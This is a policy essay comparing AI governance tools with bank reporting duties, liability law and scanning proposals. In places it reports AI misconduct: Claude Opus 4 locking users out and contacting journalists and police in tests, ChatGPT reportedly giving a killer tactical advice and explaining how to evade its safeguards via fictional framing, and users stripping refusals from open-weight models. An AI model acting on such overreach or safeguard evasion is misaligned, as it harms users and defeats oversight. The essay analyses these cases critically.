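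- A scanner on the device can reach files that the owner never sends to anyone, which police would ordinarily need a warrant to search.
- Offenders have the scanner in their hands and can study how to evade it, while malicious people can send innocent users images designed to match.
- Every phone gains a complicated new component for hackers to attack.

The objection about the list of fingerprints is the hardest to answer. Outside auditors could check the list, but a government that controls the auditors can defeat that safeguard. Client-side scanning also reaches more people than key escrow would have, because a scanner examines everyone's files without a court order or prior suspicion.

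In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to detect child-abuse material, including new images and attempts to groom children. Critics called it "chat control", because encrypted services could have complied only by scanning messages on users' devices. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit detection to suspects and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, after years of deadlock, the member states agreed on a position that would drop compulsory detection but let companies continue scanning voluntarily. Parliament and the member states then began negotiating a final text. The member states' position still requires companies to reduce risks on their services, and privacy groups worry that regulators will use that duty to press for scanning.

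Scanning what people ask a local AI model would be much less accurate than scanning for known images. There is no list of known bad questions, so the software would have to judge meaning, and a novelist's question about poison looks a lot like one from someone planning a poisoning.

### Refusals in models that users can change

Developers train most AI models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. When a local model refuses, nobody else finds out, as with the banknote check. This is close to ideal for privacy, but the person who wants the forbidden answer also controls the software and can try to remove the refusal.

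So far, users who set out to remove refusals from open-weight models have succeeded, and they have altered thousands of models this way. In work presented in 2025, Qi and colleagues found that safeguards whose designers had described them as tamper-resistant could fail under conditions only slightly different from the original tests. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove its safeguards and tested a version adapted for misuse. It released the model because that version stayed below the company's threshold for high danger.

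*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, found that a model that never learned dangerous biology is much harder to make dangerous than a model trained not to reveal it. The protection withstood substantial but not unlimited later training, and the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. This approach also works only when harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. That is more plausible for particular pathogens than for hacking, because defenders need most of the same skills as attackers.

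*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing models in use and similarly concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, but controls outside it, such as those of the platform it runs on, can survive. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20. However, Ansari judged them ready only against cooperative operators and users of low to medium skill, and found none adequate against a state. The ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results, and a second person who rated seven of the 20 agreed exactly on five.

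This suggests putting the rule in the finished product, where the maker controls more than the model. The robot vacuum cleaner can have a model that recognises faces but no software that stores them or matches them with names. Most owners will never modify a household appliance, so this is enough for a rule against identifying visitors, which still protects most of them if one owner in a thousand gets round it. A rule against helping to start an epidemic needs stronger protection, because even one person getting round it is too many.

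### Agents that obey the law

Refusals usually cover a list of topics that the developer chose. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposed a broader rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or moving money. Developers would design agents to refuse to break important laws, both when a user orders a crime and when committing one would finish a legal task faster. The law would impose duties on the agents without giving them rights.

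They argue that an executive who wants to commit fraud usually needs accountants, and some will refuse because they have a conscience or fear prison. An agent built only to obey would have neither reason to refuse. The danger is greatest in government. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have strong incentives to resist abuses of power, and that perfectly obedient AI systems could replace whole departments of them.

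Agents would often lack the facts to apply the law. An agent asked to delete old emails, for example, may not know whether they are evidence in a legal case. It can judge better if it reads more of the user's files, though if it runs locally, nobody else has to see them. Developers would also have to decide which country's laws agents should follow. An agent that obeyed Iranian law would refuse to help Gladstein's dissident plan a banned protest.

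Loopholes also limit law-following AI. LawAI, which supports the idea, accepts that the law will always have gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that exploiting a gap is legal by definition. It therefore wants Congress to approve specific government uses of AI in sensitive areas such as criminal investigation, as well as requiring that the systems follow the law. Users could probably train law-following out of an open-weight agent, as they can with other refusals, so the proposal is much more useful for governments and large companies, which outsiders can inspect, than for individuals with their own copies.

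### Assistants that report their users

A law-following agent refuses illegal requests but does not have to report them to the police. Some models have gone further than refusing. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement in tests that gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, broad access to a computer and instructions to take initiative. Anthropic had not designed this as a feature, and advised customers to be careful about giving such instructions.

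When a company is faking a drug's safety data, an assistant that reported it could protect patients, whereas refusing to format the spreadsheet would not. But an employee who finds suspicious data can ask colleagues, look for an innocent explanation and be held accountable for a false accusation. An assistant usually has only the documents it is given, which somebody may have forged to get a rival into trouble. With more than a billion users, even a tiny error rate would produce many false reports. People would also stop confiding in assistants, including people who wanted to ask whether something was illegal before doing it.

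Whether companies should alert the police about dangerous customers is a separate question, because in those cases a person can at least review the evidence first. There is much less justification for an assistant on someone's own device to report its owner. It can refuse and explain why, and at work it could refer the matter to someone the employer has named in advance. If it contacts outsiders by itself, it turns a private computer into the kind of monitored machine that Togelius and Howard feared, even though no official asked for it.

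### The objection to perfect prevention

A rule that nobody can break also has drawbacks, even if enforcing it collects no information. Participants in a 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed "perfect enforcement" as a risk, according to LawAI. Software applies the rule as its programmers understood it, which is rarely exactly what the law says. Photoshop blocked legal pictures of banknotes, and a gun detector can't tell whether a file is for a film prop. Laws also contain open-ended exceptions, such as self-defence and emergencies, and programmers can't list every case these cover in advance. When police make a mistake, the suspect can explain and a court can correct it, but the user of a locked machine has no such procedure unless its maker provides one.

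Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging service Signal, made a political version of the objection in 2013. He argued that American states legalised marijuana and same-sex marriage partly because people had broken the old laws and others could see that no harm followed. Under perfect enforcement, few voters would have had any experience that could change their minds. The argument applies well to rules about private conduct and speech, but hardly at all to rules against engineering a virus, because nobody needs to see those rules broken to learn whether they are wise.

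Built-in prevention also has advantages over punishment. It spares people fines and criminal records for something they might have done on impulse, and it treats everyone alike, whereas police choose whom to stop. But people can still find it intolerable. In 1974 models, American regulators had carmakers fit a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device reported nothing about the driver, but it sometimes treated a bag of groceries as a passenger, and drivers hated it so much that Congress banned the requirement within about a year.

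One remedy is an override, which lets a user continue after the product has refused a request and explained the rule, provided the user accepts responsibility. The record is kept only on the device. A journalist could then continue analysing leaked documents, and a doctor could proceed when an assistant wrongly refused to help with an unusual dose. Overrides suit rules whose violations a court can deal with afterwards. Developers have good reason not to offer them for the few requests that could help somebody kill thousands of people, although some legitimate researchers will then have to get their answers another way.

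## Reporting customers: banks and AI companies

A reporting duty requires a company to tell the state about certain customers or transactions, but usually leaves the customer free to carry on. This differs from a colour copier that refuses to copy a banknote, which stops the user without telling anyone else. American banks have had reporting duties for more than fifty years, so their record is a good guide to what might happen if governments made AI companies report dangerous users.

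Cash also resembles a local AI model in that two people can exchange it without any company knowing. American law deals with this by requiring monitoring at the places where cash enters and leaves the financial system.

### How the Bank Secrecy Act works

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, because banks kept too few records for investigators to follow the money of criminals and tax evaders. Later laws extended it, and it now has five main parts:

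- Banks must check who their customers are. Before opening an account, a bank takes a name, an address, a date of birth and an identification number, and verifies them.
- Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Nobody has to suspect anything.
- Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions, generally of $5,000 or more, that they suspect involve a crime. Here the bank has to use its judgement.
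- Customers may not split a transaction to avoid a cash report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money is honest.
- Banks may not tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

Suppose someone sells a boat for $18,000 in cash. If she deposits it all at once, the teller asks for identification, the bank files a form, and nothing else happens. If she deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid the form, she has committed a crime, and the bank should report her without telling her.

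In 2013 the tax authorities seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small Mexican restaurant in Iowa, on suspicion of structuring, which means keeping deposits small to avoid bank reports. She had kept her deposits under $10,000 to save the bank paperwork. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and she got the money back the following year. Congress has since restricted such seizures.

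FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two years earlier the figures were 20.9 million and 4.6 million. About 335,000 businesses file reports of some kind, including casinos and money transfer shops. Staff at 464 agencies can search the database without a warrant. They ran nearly 64 million searches in fiscal 2025, counting those by federal agencies that connect their own systems to the database.

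Banks also gather information that the law does not require. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how hard it is to add up one person's cash transactions across branches and cash machines. One large bank records the identity of anyone who handles $500 or more in cash, in case the day's total passes $10,000. Others do so for every transaction. In 2020, GAO estimated that complying with the Act directly cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each a year. The three smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1%.

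### The rulings that allowed it

The Supreme Court upheld the system six to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974. The majority reasoned that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because the banks had not handed the records to the government. It also held that the government could reasonably require banks to report their own large cash transactions. It did not decide whether the cash reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued had said they made transactions above $10,000.

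Two of the six, Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, warned in a concurrence written by Powell that financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise substantial constitutional questions.

Two years later, *United States v. Miller* settled customers' rights for most purposes. Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still in Georgia used defective subpoenas to get his records from two banks, and nobody told him. The Court held that he could not object because the records belonged to the banks, and by using a bank he had taken the risk that it would pass on his information. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that gives customers some protection when officials request their records, but the law exempts the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires.

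*Miller* is the main ruling that the Court declined to extend to phone location records in *Carpenter*. It still governs bank records.

### A threshold that never moved

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in a 1972 regulation and has never raised it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* notes that this was then more than a typical American household earned in a year. Consumer prices rose about 8.4-fold between 1970, the year of the Act, and the end of 2025, so $10,000 in 1970 is equivalent to about $84,000 now. Banks therefore now report deposits equivalent to as little as about $1,200 in 1970.

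GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation since 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that with such adjustments banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014. Inflation therefore accounts for about 19 million of last year's 21.5 million reports. Powell had worried about a significant extension of the rules, and inflation extended them without a vote in Congress or a new regulation.

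Reporting thresholds based on computing power also catch more small customers as computing gets cheaper. Raising them is harder to justify than raising the $10,000 threshold that banks have used since 1972, because better training methods make the same amount of computing more dangerous every year.

The government has also lowered the cash threshold on purpose. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money transfer shops and similar businesses in 30 California and Texas postcodes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. The aim was to catch drug cartels' money, but $200 is an ordinary amount to send to a relative. Federal judges in both states blocked the order for businesses that sued. In September 2025 FinCEN replaced it with a version that started at $1,000.

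The government has been trying to cut paperwork. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credits its recent deregulation with $10 billion in savings. Yet banks filed a million more cash reports in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. In October 2025, Republican senators proposed raising the reporting threshold to $30,000 and then adjusting it for inflation. Regulators also proposed in 2026 that companies issuing stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, run identity checks much as banks do, according to Sidley.

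### What the police get out of it

Investigators never look at most of the cash reports. GAO found that between 2014 and 2023 law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search tool to open about 5.4% of the reports filed in those years. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) had already found that the volume of reports made them slow and expensive to analyse, and that the government could cut the number substantially without harming investigations.

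Investigations also rarely begin with a cash report. The tax authority's criminal investigators are among the heaviest users of the data, and 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report under the Act. Only 9.2% of these began with a cash report, which is about 1% of all the investigations opened, while about 10% of all investigations began with a suspicious activity report.

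Governments recover only a small share of what criminals make. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the world's financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In the United States, according to FinCEN, tax investigators' cases with at least one report on the main suspect led to the seizure of an average of $799 million a year between fiscal 2023 and 2025. That is roughly a quarter of one percent of the country's yearly proceeds of crime, which the Treasury has put at about $300 billion. Other agencies also seize money, and investigators would surely have found some of the $799 million without the reports.

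Defenders of the system think these measures are inadequate, because a report that nobody reads this year may matter in five years. When the police arrest a suspected trafficker, they can look up a decade of cash deposits that no witness would remember. Nearly all the agencies that answered GAO's survey used the cash reports and considered them important. In 88.6% of the tax investigators' new cases, the main subject already had at least one report on file.

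They also argue that small reports matter. The IRS, the American tax authority, says that the median cash report used in its investigations was for about $12,000, and Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* adds that in nearly half the new cases the main subject had a report under $20,000. A threshold of $73,000 would have eliminated all of those reports. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most reports are probably for sums not far above the current threshold, so the ones that investigators use will be too. Also, 79.7% of the subjects had a suspicious activity report, so at most 9% had a cash report but no suspicious activity report.

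Deterrence is the hardest benefit to measure, since nobody can count crimes that didn't happen. But the rules plausibly make crime harder. A drug dealer with $500,000 in cash has to smuggle it, pay somebody to launder it, or send a lot of people to a lot of banks, and each of those people may talk. Much of this deterrence would remain if the threshold were higher. At $73,000, the dealer would need seven deposits instead of fifty, but banks would still have to report that pattern as suspicious.

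### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts, then at the International Monetary Fund, explained in 2007 why a reporting system can get worse as the government gets stricter. In Takáts's model, a bank sees signs of possible crime in a transaction, and the government can fine the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be criminal. Investigators have limited time and use the reports to choose their targets. The bank cannot prove how suspicious it was, so investigators cannot tell a report on a near-certain criminal from one filed out of caution.

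A bank that wants to save money will report a transaction whenever

chance that it is criminal × expected fine for silence > cost of filing a report

Suppose a report costs $50 to file, and a bank sees three groups of slightly odd transactions. The first group has 100 transactions, each with a 50% chance of being criminal. The second has 1,000, each with a 5% chance, and the third has 100,000, each with a 0.05% chance. Each group contains about 50 crimes. Investigators have time to read 1,000 reports and cannot tell which ones are most likely to describe crimes.

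| Expected fine for silence | Reports filed | Crimes among them | Crimes found by reading up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $5,000 | 1,100 | 100 | about 91 |
| $500,000 | 101,100 | 150 | 1 or 2 |

A moderate fine helps by getting the bank to report the second group, but a very large one leads it to file more reports than investigators can handle. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee that the bank would pay for each report, to discourage it from filing the weakest ones.

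Banks' actual incentives resemble the last row more than the first. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank, which had failed to monitor or report a huge volume of suspicious transactions. No bank faces similar penalties for reporting too much, and the law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they have reported. Banks also file cash reports they could legally skip. The rules exempt some businesses from these reports, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO they seldom use the exemptions because claiming one takes more work and carries more legal risk than filing.

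The model leaves out computers, which weakens it somewhat. Investigators now search the database by name or account number, so the 100,000 weak reports do not hinder a search for a particular suspect. The crying-wolf problem therefore mostly affects the search for new suspects, and matters much less when building a case against a known one. The weak reports still harm privacy, because each one puts an innocent customer's name in a police database.

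### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five were pupils at the secondary school. Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had known about some of that use.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave Canadian ministers the company's version of events. An automated system flagged the killer's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to reports quoted by Astral Codex Ten, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, and some saw signs of real violence. After the attack, OpenAI found that the killer had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

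In September the American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the killer's conversations, without naming its source. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), the article reports that ChatGPT gave tactical advice about mass killing and, on the killer's second account, explained how to get round its own safeguards by presenting scenarios as fictional. If that is accurate, the model failed to refuse before the question of reporting arose, and refusing would not have required a report to anyone. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

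It is impossible to know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, but there is some reason to think it could have helped. Police had already been to the family's home over mental health concerns, and had at one point taken guns away and later returned them. A warning about someone the police already worry about is far more useful than the same warning about a stranger. But this judgment is made in hindsight. The reviewers were looking at one account among hundreds of millions, and many people write to a chatbot about violence they will never commit.

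A bank that files a suspicious activity report often leaves the account open and doesn't tell the customer, so investigators can watch what the customer does next. By banning a potentially dangerous user, OpenAI revealed that it had noticed them, and then it lost track of them. Companies have good reasons to ban such people, above all to stop helping them. But if a company bans someone without reporting them, it can no longer see what they are doing, and nobody else starts watching.

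### What changed afterwards

OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. O'Leary said that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method and a time all in one conversation, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help judge hard cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

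Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that the promises came without a detailed plan (Global News, 2026). In March, Altman agreed to give the government a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk users, according to the minister's statement, carried by CKOM. Solomon also said OpenAI would review old cases and pass on any that met the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not confirm this.

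Ministers had threatened to regulate, and many people expected a legal duty to report. The law professor Michael Geist opposed one, arguing in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) and later writings that compulsory reporting of private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He wanted companies to publish their policies instead.

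The government largely took that route in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced in June. A company must disclose the criteria, "if any", it uses to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and how many notifications it has made (Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*). If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or hurt somebody, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. After five years, a review will consider whether to make reporting compulsory. The bill covers any system that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which Geist thinks would include every general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

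Critics fear that the bill will produce over-reporting anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* suggests that the "crisis intervention services" might include the police, and that companies will read the disclosure rule as pressure to escalate. The first point seems mistaken, since the chatbot has to direct the user to the service and the duty does not require the company to send the conversation. The second is more serious. Penalties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater. The bill does not fine a company for failing to report a particular person, but companies will know that having published a low number of notifications will look bad after the next attack.

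Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and the constitution, lists the right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), in early December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left, and amendments were due in the new year.

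Publishing the numbers is a better start than the United States made with cash reports. More than fifty years after those reports began, GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals for them, and the Treasury was more than two years late with a review that Congress had ordered. The Canadian figures would be more useful if they also showed what came of the notifications. If a company sent the police 5,000 names and four of those people turned out to be dangerous, nearly all its reports would be false alarms, but the total alone would make the company look diligent.

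### What AI companies know and whom they tell

AI companies generally know less than banks about who their customers are. Most people can open a chatbot account with an email address or a phone number, and paying customers also give a name with their card. Checks are stricter for riskier uses. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. It also estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and adults it mistakes for minors can send a selfie or an identity document to prove their age.

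AI companies know far more than banks about what their customers think. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers then check the context, because the software may miss a user's intent. The reviewers can dismiss the alarm, ban the user or refer the case to the police. Banned users can appeal, but bank customers cannot appeal a secret report about them.

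Companies also keep the conversations for a while. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them. Otherwise it keeps them for about 30 days after the user deletes them, though it may hold conversations that break its rules for two years. Courts can override these limits. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright suit. The order lasted several months and applied to people who had nothing to do with the case.

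AI companies in the United States already have one reporting duty. An online service that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, a report can include the material itself and details of the user and the child. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It can file several on one person. At that rate, OpenAI alone sends about a twentieth as many reports as all American financial institutions send about suspicious transactions.

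Government requests to OpenAI are much rarer but growing. In the same six months, governments asked OpenAI for account details without conversations 620 times, for conversations 146 times, and for urgent help 28 times. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 224, 75 and 10 such requests for the previous six months.

The child abuse law requires companies to report what they find, but does not require them to look. The distinction matters because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and leaves companies free to examine their own servers. If Congress ordered AI companies to search everybody's conversations for signs of crime, judges might well treat the companies as acting for the police, and the searches would then need a warrant or have to fall under an exception. The Supreme Court let Congress require cash reports partly because they concerned the bank's own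 transactions. Those reports consist of names, numbers and dates. *Miller* would be a poor guide to a person's conversations with a chatbot, which can include medical fears, marital problems and half-formed plans.

### Customers who leave

Reporting duties can cover any company that runs a model for other people, including one that hosts an open-weight model. They cannot cover models that people run on their own computers, so someone banned from ChatGPT can switch to one of those and continue unobserved.

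Many will not bother to switch to a model that no company monitors. The Tumbler Ridge killer already had a warning that OpenAI was watching, and went back to OpenAI. People who act on impulse, or who do not think of themselves as criminals, may well stay with whatever is on their phone, just as some criminals still take bags of cash to banks. Reporting is likely to work best on these people and worst on careful planners, who are also most likely to attempt something more destructive than a shooting. For a few months after each advance, the strongest models are available only from companies, so even a careful planner has to choose between a better model and a private one. That choice matters little to someone planning a shooting, because an old model is good enough to discuss it with.

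Honest users will leave as well. A teenager who thinks a chatbot might call the police may stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts, and then it cannot steer her towards help. She can talk to a local model in private, but nobody will notice if it responds badly.

Lawmakers relied on the fact that criminals with a lot of cash eventually want to put it in a bank or buy something large, so they never tried to record every exchange of banknotes between people. As criminals changed their habits, lawmakers extended reporting duties to car dealers, jewellers and other businesses that receive more than $10,000 in cash, which filed about 420,000 such reports in fiscal 2025. Similarly, someone who plans a crime with a local model usually also has to do something outside the computer, such as buying a weapon or moving stolen money, and the sellers and banks involved may already have duties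 to check or report. An AI company's report may reveal months of a customer's private thoughts, far more than a gun shop's report of one purchase.

The more intrusive way to close the gap would be to report people who move to tools that no company monitors. In December 2020, the Treasury proposed that cryptocurrency exchanges report any transfer above $10,000 to or from a wallet kept on a person's own device, where no company can check the owner's identity. After heavy opposition, the Biden administration never made the rule final. The equivalent for AI would be to make Hugging Face register the people who download powerful models and also report them to the government. Most of the names would belong to programmers, students and ordinary businesses.

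## Liability after harm

Liability requires no surveillance before harm occurs, whereas a reporting duty makes a company watch its customers in case one of them turns out to be dangerous. When a product injures someone, that person sues whoever caused the injury for damages. The chance of paying damages makes other companies take more care, much as the chance of a fine does.

Liability relies on the injured person to detect the harm. If a robot vacuum cleaner catches fire, its owner knows, and the court has to examine only that machine and its manufacturer. Liability works badly when victims never learn what harmed them, or when the wrongdoer has disappeared or has no money.

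### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence, an injured person has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays even if they were careful. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In Europe, the claimant has to prove the defect but not that anybody was careless. American courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was practical, which is close to a negligence test.

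Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner in 10,000 has a battery fire that does €50,000 of damage, an average of €5 per machine. A €2 switch would prevent the fires. A maker that leaves it out is negligent, since the switch costs less than the harm it prevents. Under strict liability the maker pays for every fire, so it fits the switch to save money. If the switch costs €8, makers will leave it out under either rule. Under negligence the victims bear the cost of the fires, while under strict liability the maker pays and adds about €5 to the price.

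Strict liability usually needs less evidence, because the court does not have to reconstruct which precautions the maker considered.

### Shavell's four tests

Governments can also regulate safety directly, by setting standards and inspecting firms before anyone gets hurt. The Harvard economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four tests for choosing between the two:

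- Who knows more about the risk. If a firm understands its product better than officials do, liability lets it work out which precautions are worth taking.
- Whether the wrongdoer could pay. A firm has little reason to fear a judgment far beyond its means, so regulation has the advantage.
- Whether victims are likely to sue. They may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to bother.
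- What each system costs to run. Inspectors cost money every year, but courts get involved only after harm.

Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine conduct only when somebody has suffered harm. Negligence also requires less surveillance for the same reason. If 10 of 10,000 firms injure someone in a year, courts will examine those 10, while inspectors who visit 500 firms will mostly read the records of firms that have hurt nobody.

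Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation as well. AI can cause both kinds of harm, so by his reasoning liability alone would suit some uses of AI but not others.

| Test | Faulty robot vacuum cleaner | Biased workplace tool | Anonymous user of a local model who causes mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The maker | The supplier and employer, if they check | Only the user |
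| Can the wrongdoer pay? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Is a suit likely? | Yes, after a fire | Rarely | Only if someone identifies the user |
| What does it cost to run? | Little, since accidents are rare | A lot per case | Little, because there is hardly ever a case |

Liability works well when the vacuum cleaner causes a fire, but much less well when it breaks the rule against identifying visitors by their faces, because a visitor would probably never find out.

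The workplace tool has the same problem. Suppose an employer uses AI to shortlist staff for promotion, and it rejects 30% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. Of every 40 women rejected, 30 would have been rejected without the bias, so each has only a one in four chance that bias caused her rejection. An ordinary injury claim generally requires a chance greater than one in two. Discrimination law helps by letting claimants rely on statistics about the whole group, but a single worker seldom has them, so someone with access to the employer's records has to look for the pattern.

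Liability fails almost completely against an anonymous attacker, who may never be identified, may have died in the attack, and could not pay compensation for a thousand deaths.

### When the damage exceeds the wrongdoer's assets

Suppose a small company with €2 million in assets sells an AI agent that updates the software of water utilities. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will cause €500 million of damage. Thorough testing would cost €100,000 a year and remove the risk.

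Suppose a company with €2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does €500 million in damage, and testing that would prevent it costs €100,000 a year. The expected damage is €5 million a year, so the testing is well worth its cost to society. But the company can lose only the €2 million it has, so its own expected loss is €20,000 a year, and it saves €80,000 a year by not testing. If the accident happens, the victims recover less than half a cent for each euro they lost. Raising the damages would not change the company's incentive, because it already stands to lose everything it has. It would need more than €10 million in assets before testing paid off.

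Some AI companies that people have sued are already bankrupt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. Bidding for its assets was to start at $20 million, less than 40 cents for each dollar owed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", though Law360 emphasises the cost of development.

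Families of teenagers who died by suicide or suffered psychological harm sued both Character.AI and Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to Google (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The two companies agreed in January to settle, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). Victims often look for a richer defendant like Google, but there isn't always one. When voice actors sued the AI company Lovo for allegedly copying their voices, its bankruptcy paused the case. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

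Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If the agent company had to carry €500 million of cover, a fair premium would be about €5 million a year without testing and close to nothing with it, so the company would either test or leave the business. This works only if the insurer can check whether the company tests. Otherwise the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same premium, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to test. For this reason Shavell has analysed forbidding liability insurance as well as requiring it. An insurer that does check acts as a private inspector, and may ask to see records about the company's customers.

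Liability insurance for AI could follow the example of the American nuclear industry. Each operator has to buy $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a serious accident all of them pay into a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Officials know where every reactor is, but a government would need a register of people who run local models before it could require them to have insurance.

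In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging AI developers for the risk of disasters too large to insure, through strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate how close a minor accident came to a disaster, and some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first. Insurers are also wary, and since January 2026 standard policy wording in the United States has let them exclude claims over generative AI from general business cover.

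### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) rewrote the EU's product liability law. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

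Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner pushes an electric heater against a curtain, because its model has mistaken the heater for a chair, and starts a fire. The owner's case would go roughly like this:

1. She has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.
2. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate.
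3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.
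5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The maker cannot avoid liability through its contract with the injured person or by printing a long list of warnings. It also stays responsible for faults that its later software updates introduce.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. If a vacuum cleaner contains a free model from a university, the owner can claim from the manufacturer without finding out who trained the model. This gives the manufacturer good reason to test the model before using it, and officials learn nothing about anyone's home.

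It is less clear when an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption, and courts will probably have to decide. The law describes software whose source code is open and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute, but some developers publish weights under more restrictive licences. A free model may also count as commercial if a company gives it away to attract customers to its paid services.

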